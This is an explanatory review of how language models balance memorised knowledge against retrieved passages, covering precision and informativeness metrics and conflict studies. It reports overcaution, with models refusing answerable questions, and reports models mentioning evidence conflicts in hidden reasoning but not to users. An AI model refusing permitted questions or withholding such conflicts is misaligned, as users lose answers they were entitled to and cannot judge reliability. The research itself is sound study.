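# Parametric and retrieved knowledge in LLM answers: the trade-off between factual precision and informativeness

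## What are an LLM's two sources of knowledge, and how are precision and informativeness measured?

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Training also stores facts in the weights. For example, a model trained on thousands of pages that mention Paris will correctly complete "the capital of France is" without looking anything up. What a model can state from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge ("parameter" is another word for a weight), or more commonly its memory.

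A model's weights don't contain a company's private files or last night's election result, and updating them takes more training, which is expensive. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes incomplete and outdated knowledge as weaknesses that extra text in the input can offset. Passages that a search step fetches for a question and adds to the model's input are called retrieved text, and the knowledge they contain is contextual knowledge. Answering with retrieved text in the input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

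In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues tested models on real Google queries. For each query, a retriever, a separate program that ranks passages by their relevance to a question, picked eight passages from a Wikipedia collection of 21 million. The model received these passages with the question and the instruction "Please answer the following question given the following passages", then wrote its answer.

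Nothing in the weights changes during all this, so the memory stays available too. A finished answer carries no mark to show which words came from a passage and which from training. Sometimes the passage and the memory give different answers, and that is a knowledge conflict. (Augenstein calls it a context-memory conflict, to keep it apart from the case where the training data itself contained contradictory versions of a fact.)

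Most people encounter RAG in a search engine. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results pages, reach more than 2 billion users. A Gemini model writes each summary from web pages and cites them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Queries phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7% of the time. Across all the Overviews they collected, the median number of cited links was eight.

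A model that answers well from memory may not answer well from a supplied document. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the two skills separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Their memory test consists of short questions to be answered without search, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). In their grounding test, the model receives a document and a request, with instructions to use only the document. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on grounding (69.0% to 74.2%). The small model GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on memory and 58.3% on grounding. The memory scores are low partly because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), another memory test, also bars search, because a search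 tool would make it impossible to tell what the weights alone can supply.

### True, supported and useful

A claim in an answer can be true, supported by the retrieved text, or useful to the person who asked, and any one of these can fail while the others hold. People easily confuse the three, probably because all of them hold when RAG works well.

Agreement with the retrieved text is called faithfulness, and a faithful claim can be false. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023) describes a test in which annotators altered passages to contradict well-known facts. One altered passage dates the American release of the first iPhone to 2002 instead of 2007. A model that answers "2002" is faithful to the passage but wrong. The alteration lets experimenters identify the source of the answer, because "2002" must have come from the passage and "2007" from the model's memory.

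Passages like that also appear on the web outside experiments. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) recounts how reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked up a company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs. The company existed as a legal entity, but the website was fiction, and the reporters could find no trace elsewhere of its chief executive or chief technology officer. Any model that summarised the site faithfully would have repeated its false claims.

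An unfaithful claim can also be true. In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, a user asked where the band One Direction are from. GPT-3.5 answered London, England, which matched the reference answer, but also mentioned the Irish town of Mullingar. The addition was correct, but no passage in the input contained it. Mullingar is therefore an error under a rule that every claim needs support in the passages, although a fan of the band would probably prefer the answer that includes it.

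Xu and colleagues broke the Overviews they collected into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the cited pages. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. In 7.0% of cases no cited page mentioned the claim, in 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and in 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11.0% is not a measure of how many claims are false. For queries in the climate category, mostly about the weather, the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Google's use of live weather feeds. The temperature in an Overview could be right when Google displayed it, but the cited page showed a new figure by the time the researchers' program captured it. The program also skipped social media and video pages. If those pages supported every unsupported claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported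 rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining claims are plainly wrong. One Overview described the crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the pages it cited described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

An answer can be true and faithful to its source without being useful. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is fully supported by the report but gives none of the reasons. A benchmark that checked only for support would reward this answer, so Cheng and colleagues added a second check, in which judge models assess whether the response addresses the request. Responses that do not address it count as inaccurate, even if they are well grounded.

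The 2023 grounding paper builds a related safeguard into its definition of grounding. An answer is truly grounded only if it uses all the knowledge in the supplied text that the question requires and adds no knowledge from anywhere else. Write G for the facts in the text that the question requires, C for all the facts in the text, and A for the facts in the answer. The definition then asks for

G ⊆ A ⊆ C

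so that the answer contains everything in G and nothing outside C. The paper's example is a recruiter who gives a model a candidate's résumé. Leaving out a qualification breaks the first half of the definition and harms the candidate; adding one from memory breaks the second half and harms the other applicants. Across the 13 models in the study, additions were the more common fault.

Instructions to deployed models usually include only the rule against adding information. A typical instruction from the FACTS prompts is "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." Below, "strict grounding" means the rule that every claim in an answer must have support in the retrieved text (A ⊆ C). This rule does not require the retrieved text to be true, and an answer with almost no claims can satisfy it.

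### Counting claims

To measure how much of an answer is true, researchers need a unit to count. Whole answers and even sentences are too coarse, because they can mix true and false information. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. The paper therefore counts atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "Napoleon is a French general" contains two: that he is French, and that he is a general. Atomic facts are more commonly called claims.

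Min and colleagues tested their measure, FActScore, by asking three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a language model's draft. Other annotators then looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's FActScore is the average over the answers it gave. InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%, both from memory alone. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which software retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model judges each fact against them. Most later users of FActScore need the automatic version because paying people to check thousands of biographies is too expensive.

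The share of an answer's claims that survive such a check is its factual precision. With T claims in the answer, of which S have support,

P = S / T.

"Support" in this formula means support from a reference source that the evaluator picks, such as Wikipedia, not from the passages the model received. If the model copies a false claim from one of those passages, the claim is faithful to the passage but still counts against precision, provided that the reference source has the facts right. Min and colleagues define precision relative to a source that users trust and do not claim to measure truth in general. In what follows, a "true" claim means one that the reference source supports.

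Min and colleagues point out that a system can raise its precision by writing less, or by refusing questions it would probably get wrong, since refusals are left out of the average. On the short-answer memory test of Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions and was right on 64.3% of those it attempted. OpenAI's earlier model o3 declined only 1.9% and was right on 58.2% of its attempts. GPT-5 was clearly more precise, but o3 gave slightly more correct answers over the whole test, 57.0% against 55.7%, because it attempted more questions.

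*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) deals with the loophole by adding a measure of quantity, and also changes how claims are extracted and checked. FActScore breaks everything in a text into claims. This works for biographies, but explanatory prose can include statements that no source could confirm or refute, such as that a plant pigment "is like a superhero cape". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a language model decides whether up to ten search results support the claim.

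A claim that VeriScore labels unsupported is not necessarily false. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found that the results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because no search result addressed some part of the claim. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues grouped them with the inconclusive cases as unsupported.

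For quantity, Song and colleagues use a formula from an earlier measure called SAFE. It sets a budget of K claims, the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks, and defines recall as

R = min(1, S / K).

Recall normally means the share of a known list of items that a system finds, but nobody can list every fact that a good biography should contain. Recall is therefore measured here against a target number of supported claims, K. Any supported claim counts towards K, and claims beyond K do not raise recall further. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of task, at the median number of claims that the tested models produced.

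The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of zero when no claim has support. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an answer cannot make up for a very poor score on one side with a perfect score on the other. Take K = 20. An answer with three claims, all true, has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.15, and scores 0.26. An answer with forty claims of which half are true has perfect recall and a precision of 0.50, and scores 0.67.

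The number of supported claims, S, is also a reasonable measure of informativeness, and recall is the same number on a scale from 0 to 1. Some papers instead count every claim in an answer, true or not, and the two counts can give quite different results. InstructGPT's biographies contained 26.3 facts on average and PerplexityAI's 40.8, so by the raw count PerplexityAI provided about one and a half times as much information. Multiplying each figure by the system's FActScore gives a rough estimate of 11 supported facts against 29, a ratio of more than two and a half. The raw count also rises whenever a model makes something up, so it can overstate how much a reader learns. Informativeness figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same count.

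Neither count measures whether the information was what the asker wanted. A true but off-topic sentence adds as much to S as a true answer does, unless someone filters it out first. Min and colleagues filtered out such facts by labeling them "irrelevant". This label made up 14.8% of the labels for PerplexityAI, largely because the system copied search results that had little to do with the person in question. This and other weaknesses of the measures affect how much readers can trust the gains that papers report.

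### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short biography, and K is 20. The retriever finds passages that yield 10 claims, of which 8 are true. The model could add 10 claims from memory that aren't in the passages. Of these, 9 are true if the subject is famous, but only 5 if the subject is obscure.

These numbers are invented, but Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision did fall, from 80% to 16%, as the people it described became more obscure.

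| Answer | Claims (T) | True (S) | False | P | R | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grounding, either subject | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Passages plus memory, famous subject | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Passages plus memory, obscure subject | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

For the famous subject, adding the recalled claims more than doubles the number of true claims and also raises precision, so there is no trade-off between precision and informativeness. The strictly grounded answer is better only on faithfulness, since the passages support all 10 of its claims but only 10 of the 20 in the longer answer.

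The trade-off arises with the obscure subject. The longer answer adds 5 true claims and 5 false ones, and precision drops from 0.80 to 0.65 because the recalled claims are less reliable than the passages. Counting claims alone would not show the difference between the two subjects, since both longer answers contain 20.

F1@K also rises for the obscure subject, from 0.53 to 0.65, even though the number of false claims increases from 2 to 7. But with K = 10, adding the same recalled claims slightly lowers the score, from 0.80 for the strictly grounded answer to 0.79 for the longer one.

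## What do models do with their own knowledge when they are given retrieved text?

A passage in the input tends to keep a model from using facts it remembers, even facts it states correctly when asked directly, and even when no one has told it to keep to the passage. The worked example assumed instead that a model free to use its memory adds every relevant claim it can recall, which real models often don't do.

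### Known facts that go unused

Earlier studies tested contradictory and irrelevant passages separately. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines both in one benchmark, EchoQA, which sorts passages by their relation to what a model has memorised. For a model that can state that the earth is spherical, a supportive passage repeats this fact, a conflicting one describes the earth as flat, and an irrelevant one mentions only that the earth orbits the sun. A complementary passage might read "Z-man was born on earth", with a question about the shape of the planet Z-man was born on. The model then needs the passage to identify the planet and its memory to supply the shape.

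A test like this means little unless the model has learned the fact. Cheng, Pan and colleagues therefore asked six models about each fact and discarded, for each model, the facts it got wrong. The questions were multiple choice, so some lucky guesses probably got through. The default prompt allowed the models to use memory: "Combine the given information and your OWN knowledge to answer questions."

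The scientific questions came from ALCUNA, a dataset of organisms invented by altering the properties of real ones. Every question had an "unknown" option, and the table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose it.

| Model | No context | Complementary context | Same context, stronger instruction | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66 | 46 | 35 | 21 |
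| GPT-4o | 36 | 60 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 76 | 68 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 24 | 63 | 24 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18 | 59 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 40 | 81 | 74 | 29 |

Five of the six models became less willing to answer after receiving half of what they needed. The no-context column is a poor baseline, though, because a model can guess from an invented organism's name even without a description. A "dogcat", for example, presumably has something in common with dogs and cats. Cheng, Pan and colleagues read 200 answers in which Llama 3.1-70B had been right without context and went wrong with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and often declared the information insufficient. Part of the increased reluctance to answer therefore comes from models no longer guessing. o1-preview's 66% may be sensible caution about an organism it had been given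 no description of.

The last column is a better comparison. Writing the memorised fact into the prompt cut GPT-4o's rate from 60% to 8%, and Llama 3.1-70B's from 63% to almost zero. Both models had already given that fact correctly when asked for it alone, so the prompt added no new information.

Irrelevant context had a similar effect. On factual questions that the models could answer from memory, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1-70B 55%, and o1-preview 6%. When the passage contradicted what the models remembered, few of them other than o1-preview kept their own answer more than 10% of the time.

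Stronger instructions recovered some of this. The version in the table, which told the model that the information was "NOT SUFFICIENT" and that it should use its own knowledge, brought GPT-4o down to 27% and Llama 3.1-70B to 24%, but barely changed the result for Qwen 2-7B. A still stronger version required the model to write out what it knew before answering. With irrelevant context, this pushed the "unknown" rate below 5% for all six models on the factual questions. It was less effective when the context contradicted what the model knew. On scientific and factual questions, few models kept their own answer more than 60% of the time. Neither instruction is very useful in a real product, as Cheng, Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because whoever writes the prompt doesn't know in advance whether the passages will be sufficient.

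### How much memory remains in a longer answer

EchoQA questions require a single choice, but a model asked for a description can add recalled facts one by one without combining them with the passage. Models use more of their own knowledge in these descriptions. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) built the WikiAtomic dataset from 200 Wikipedia articles, each reduced to 50 one-fact sentences. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic.

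They then also split each answer into one-fact sentences, and a program scored how strongly the context implied each one, from 0 to 1. Sentences that scored above 0.5 counted as coming from the context, and the rest as coming from the model's memory. In one example, GPT-4o received four sentences about the Boeing 717, repeated them, and added that the aircraft seats up to 117 passengers, which counted as memory.

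The models drew an average of 44% of their sentences from memory when given 10 context sentences, and 33% when given 30 or more. The small model Phi-3 raises this average, and the other eight models drew about 31% of their sentences from memory at the largest context size. The absolute number of recalled sentences fell sharply as soon as the models received their first few context sentences, and never returned to its earlier level.

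The labels are rough, so the percentages are less precise than they look. A sentence that the context doesn't imply could be a recalled fact or an invention. Because the models had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia articles in training, some sentences labelled as context could have come from memory instead. Leaving out sentences with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 did not change the pattern.

Tao and colleagues also tried a strict instruction, "Using the provided context only", on 20 of the topics, and recalled sentences almost disappeared. A third of a descriptive answer normally comes from memory, but models can evidently leave memory out when told to.

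### Do models of 2025 and 2026 behave the same way?

Models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 seem to cope better with irrelevant context. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models facts from Wikidata, a public database, that belonged to a different question. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge. Their average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.231, against 0.299 with no facts at all. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong facts (0.387 against 0.334), as did GPT-5 Mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their score. The two conditions used differently worded prompts, which could explain some or all of the average drop, so the safest reading is that irrelevant facts now do little harm on average but still badly affect particular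 models.

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (January 2026) also found large differences between models. For each model, it took the scientific questions that the model answered correctly with no context and measured the share that it got wrong with retrieval. This share was low for some models, while others frequently dropped correct answers in favour of misleading passages.

Relevant passages may now be a bigger problem than irrelevant ones. *IRB* (2026) includes questions that rest on a false premise, which models should reject. Models did best when they could spot the false premise unaided and the retriever returned obviously useless documents, which they ignored. Being able to spot the premise helped less when the retriever found the right documents, because the models then tended to attempt an answer. EchoQA (2024) found a milder version of this effect. Its models recalled more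 of their own knowledge with irrelevant context than with complementary or conflicting context.

A model's prior knowledge also affects its answers when a passage contains everything the question requires. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, then the same texts with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models reasoned worse over the invented versions, with drops of up to 15.7%. When they failed, however, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so familiarity seems to help a model reason about a text in some way other than supplying the answer. *SynthWorlds* (2025) compared questions about real entities with the same questions about renamed ones. Adding retrieval increased the advantage of real entities by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though retrieval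 supplied the facts in both cases.

### Why copying is easier than recall

To copy an answer, a model only has to find it in the input, whereas recall can fail even when the fact is in the weights. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to produce 26–34% of them when answering directly. Letting the models reason first cuts failures to 11–12%.

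Combining recalled facts is even harder. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that take two facts to answer, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used only facts that each model could state individually. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models were right every time when the prompt contained both facts, under invented names so that memory couldn't help, but only 37–64% of the time when they had to recall both.

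This complicates the EchoQA result, because if models struggle to combine recalled facts even without a passage, some of the apparent suppression by the context may be an ordinary difficulty with using memory in a two-step question. Detkov and colleagues didn't test questions with one fact in the prompt and the other only in memory, so their results can't show how much of it this explains. EchoQA's models could also write out their reasoning, which should have made combining the facts easier.

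Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for the asymmetry inside the model. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, on pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. In one pair, the first sentence stated that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas, and the second only mentioned the Americas in a remark about heirloom seeds. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence is a vector that separates ignoring the context from using it. Adding this vector to the activations should push the model towards recalling its own knowledge, and subtracting it should push the model towards copying the context.

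Subtracting 3 times the vector was enough to cause copying. This worked at any of three places in the input and hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall took 30 times the vector, worked only when applied to the words of the false answer, and made the output much less fluent. At best, this intervention raised the share of memorised answers on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, from near zero to 66% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in OLMo 2 1B. When it succeeded, the model's attention shifted from the false answer in the passage to the subject of the question. Intervening on the last token of the input reduced copying but did not restore the memorised answer.

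However, the prompt in these experiments favours the conclusion. It included the instruction "Copy the minimal exact answer span from context if present", so every push towards recall was also a push against the instructions, as Farahani and colleagues point out. Their models are also very small by current standards, with one or two billion parameters.

Training may also contribute to the asymmetry. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that instruction training teaches models to answer either from a supplied context or from memory, with little practice at combining the two.

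### When does the passage win a conflict?

Studies of knowledge conflict report very different results. One from 2021 found that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, while one from 2024 found that they followed the passage they were given about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that such studies measured different situations. He tested three of these situations on five models in May 2026.

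In the first situation, the model sees a one-sentence document with a false answer, followed by the question. In the second, it answers from memory, then sees the document and the question again in the next turn. In the third, the prompt names the source to use. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the document's answer. "Obscure" and "well-known" are the bottom and top thirds of the 450 questions by Wikipedia page views.

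| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

Ordinary RAG most closely resembles the first situation, in which the model nearly always follows the document. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 40%, and following a document doesn't reduce accuracy when the model's own answer would also have been wrong. But even in a variant where the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it switched to the document's answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

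A model relies more on its memory when it answers first, particularly for well-known facts. This probably depends on how often a fact appeared in training, for which page views are a rough proxy. Earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that whether a fact changes over time predicted resistance to context better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for how often a fact's Wikidata entry had been edited, but his questions are mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

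Instructions made the largest difference. All five models followed the document essentially every time when told to use only that. GPT-5.5 followed the document just 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge instead, but Llama and DeepSeek were far less likely to obey that instruction.

The wording of the evidence matters too. The 2021 study swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage unchanged, so other details still pointed to the original answer. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between 47% and 96% to this difference, though he did not vary it in his own experiment.

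### Suppressed memory and ignored evidence in the same model

Models can trust a retrieved passage too much or too little. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that agreed or disagreed with their memory, and varied which of the two they were supposed to use. A later version of the paper added GPT-5.2, from December 2025. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting one, and only 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed.

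A model's own knowledge and the retrieved text both influence its next-token predictions, and an instruction changes their relative influence but doesn't switch either off. The model can therefore follow a convincing but wrong passage even when it has memorised the correct answer, or give a strongly memorised answer when the user asked it to follow the passage. The second error is the dangerous one when the memorised answer is out of date. Kortukov and colleagues (2024), whom Sun and colleagues cite, found that models were more likely to stick to a wrong memorised answer if it appeared anywhere in the retrieved document, even as a distraction.

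These results seem inconsistent with the perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found under a document-only instruction, probably because the tasks differed. His document was a single sentence that stated the answer outright, while the tasks Sun and colleagues set often required some paraphrase or inference. When they asked models only to extract a sentence from the passage, a conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference. Memory seems to interfere once the model has to interpret the text.

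A reader usually can't tell that any of this has happened. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) checked whether five models pointed out conflicts between the evidence and their memory. Gemini and the two open-weight models did so substantially more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the explanation meant for the user, while Claude did the reverse. The models gave the fewest warnings on the psychology questions, where false evidence misled them most often.

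## Why does ignoring memory make answers less informative?

Under strict grounding, a model can't use a true and relevant fact from its training if the retrieved passages don't contain it. The loss of information depends on how much the passages leave out and how much of that the model learned in training. The loss can be greater still because a model instructed to stay within the passages sometimes omits facts that they do contain.

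### When the passages cover part of the question

Suppose a student asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. The assistant's reference material covers only the first two points. If the assistant must answer only from that material, it will leave the third question unanswered, even if it could give the usual grade requirement from memory.

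Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, built 30 cases like this from three-part questions, with material covering one, two or all three parts. When the prompt didn't explain how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then told the models to answer only from the material and to point out anything it didn't cover. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, but Llama began to withhold 7% of the parts the material did cover.

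The instruction removed nearly everything the model had been adding from memory. Mohammadi didn't check whether the removed claims were true, so it is unclear how much useful information the answers lost. His test counts any claim about a part that wasn't covered as an error, even if the claim is correct.

Gaps in the retrieved text can be very common. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) took 3,444 facts from a medical database, each naming a disease that a drug treats or must not be given for. They searched each drug's Wikipedia article and a set of research abstracts, and found the exact disease for only 22.5% of the facts.

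However, the model often doesn't know the facts missing from the passages. On a related sample of 1,800 facts, Qwen2.5-7B had to pick the right disease from five options, so random guessing would score 20%. It was right 65.7% of the time when the drug's Wikipedia article named the disease, but only 32.0% of the time when the article mentioned neither the disease nor its wider family. Allowing for lucky guesses, the model knew roughly 15% of the facts in this second group. Well-documented facts tend to be in both the passages and the weights, which limits what memory can add. A larger model would presumably know more.

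### When the model refuses

A refusal can also lose information that the passages support. Suppose a page mentions only that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, while the question asks for the exact disease, *Klebsiella* pneumonia. A helpful answer would be "pneumonia, but the page doesn't specify the type". A model told to answer only when the evidence is clear may decline, so the reader doesn't even learn that the drug treats pneumonia.

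Rayeed and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They told the models to choose "Not enough information to tell" when a page named only a broad category. Refusals rose by 15.2 percentage points on such pages, as intended. They also rose by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, which lowered the share of correct answers by 6.3 points.

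Other tests have also found unnecessary refusals. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions despite having enough information, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 21.3%. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on questions it could usually answer from memory. The model refused none of them without passages, but refused 35.5% when the input included ten irrelevant passages.

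But models are often less likely to refuse when a page gives partial support than when it is irrelevant. In the *CLADE* experiments, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised refusals by 28.5 points compared with no page, while a page that named only the family raised them by 14.7. On the moxifloxacin question, all five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of declining. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) likewise found that answering on insufficient information was a major source of error. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. So partial evidence doesn't reliably cause refusals, and how much refusals reduce informativeness depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

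### When a link is missing

Some questions need several facts in sequence. Suppose a user asks when the director of *Jaws* was born, and the retriever finds a biography of Steven Spielberg that gives his birth year, 1946, but doesn't mention the film. Almost any model has memorized that Spielberg directed *Jaws*, but strict grounding bars it from using that fact, so it can't give the birth year even though the biography does. *SURE-RAG* (2026) includes this case in its definition of insufficient evidence, where the search finds support for one step of a question but misses another.

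The problem gets worse with each extra step. If the retriever finds each necessary fact with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all k of them with probability

pᵏ.

With p = 0.8, that is 64% for two facts and 51% for three. If the model can supply a missing fact from memory with probability r, the chance of having every fact rises to

(p + (1 − p)r)ᵏ.

With r = 0.5, this gives 81% for two facts and 73% for three. These numbers are invented. Real models would probably gain less, since Detkov and colleagues found that they often fail to combine facts they can recall one at a time. The same experiments suggest that memory can help even when the prompt contains every link. On six-step questions, models scored 4–29% when the facts in the prompt had invented names, and 36–71% when they had real ones.

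Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's memory can make up for information missing from the supplied text. They wrote questions about electronic products that needed one piece of information from the text and another from older documents. The small model ChatGLM3-6B, after practice on similar questions, answered 7.1% of them completely. Further training on the older documents raised this to 20.0%, while putting the missing information in the prompt instead raised it to 42.1%. The gain from memory was therefore a little over a third of the gain from text. The shortfall was partly due to poor memorisation, since after the extra training the model correctly answered only 38.3% of questions about the older documents when given no passages.

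### The facet-level study

The experiments so far mostly isolate one cause. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compared whole answers with and without access to memory. It used 1,500 medical questions based on clinical guidelines and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a Wikipedia-based dataset whose questions usually require facts from more than one article.

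They first split each question into sub-questions, which they call facets. For the medical questions, GPT-4o mini did the splitting. For HotpotQA, they turned the dataset's own supporting sentences into questions. This produced 11,007 medical facets and 24,039 from HotpotQA. A retriever then fetched five short passages for each facet, and three models answered it in three modes:

- Evidence only: the model must use only the passages, and must reply NO_ANSWER if they don't clearly support an answer.
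- Evidence plus memory: the model may use the passages and its general knowledge.
- Memory only: the model receives no passages.

The same model then combined its facet answers into one final answer. The score is F1, which here measures the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. (It is a different measure from F1@K, which counts claims.)

| Questions | Model | Evidence only | Evidence plus memory | Memory only |
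|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, complex | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| Medical, complex | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Medical, complex | Llama-3-8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| HotpotQA, hard | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Llama-3-8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

Allowing memory roughly doubled Gemini's score on the complex medical questions. In every row of the table, evidence alone scored lower than memory alone. But on HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, which connect facts across documents, evidence alone beat memory alone for all three models (0.561 to 0.476 for Gemini), apparently because the passages supplied links that the models couldn't recall or combine. Evidence plus memory still scored highest.

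One HotpotQA question asks about the national descent of an Ottoman Grand Vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated. GPT-4o mini gave the reference answer, "Serb", from memory alone. It answered "Bosnian" when given passages and allowed to use memory, and declined to answer in the evidence-only mode. Elchafei and colleagues present this as a case where retrieval suppressed correct knowledge in all three models. But Gemini answered "Bosnian" in every mode and Llama never answered "Serb", so only GPT-4o mini showed any sign of knowing the answer, and its one short answer could have been a lucky guess. The evidence-only instruction also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini got the question wrong even when it was allowed to use memory alongside the passages.

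### Do the scores measure informativeness?

A refusal shares no words with the reference answer, so even a sensible refusal scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer. Only the evidence-only prompt asked the models to refuse when unsure. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of banning memory.

Wrong answers can score well. If the reference is "Give 40 mg once daily", the answer "Give 20 mg once daily" matches four words out of five and scores 0.80. On medical questions, a model that guesses in the right vocabulary will score higher than one that declines, even if its guess is dangerous. Elchafei and colleagues also report BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words. It also favours evidence plus memory, but neither metric shows whether a refusal was justified.

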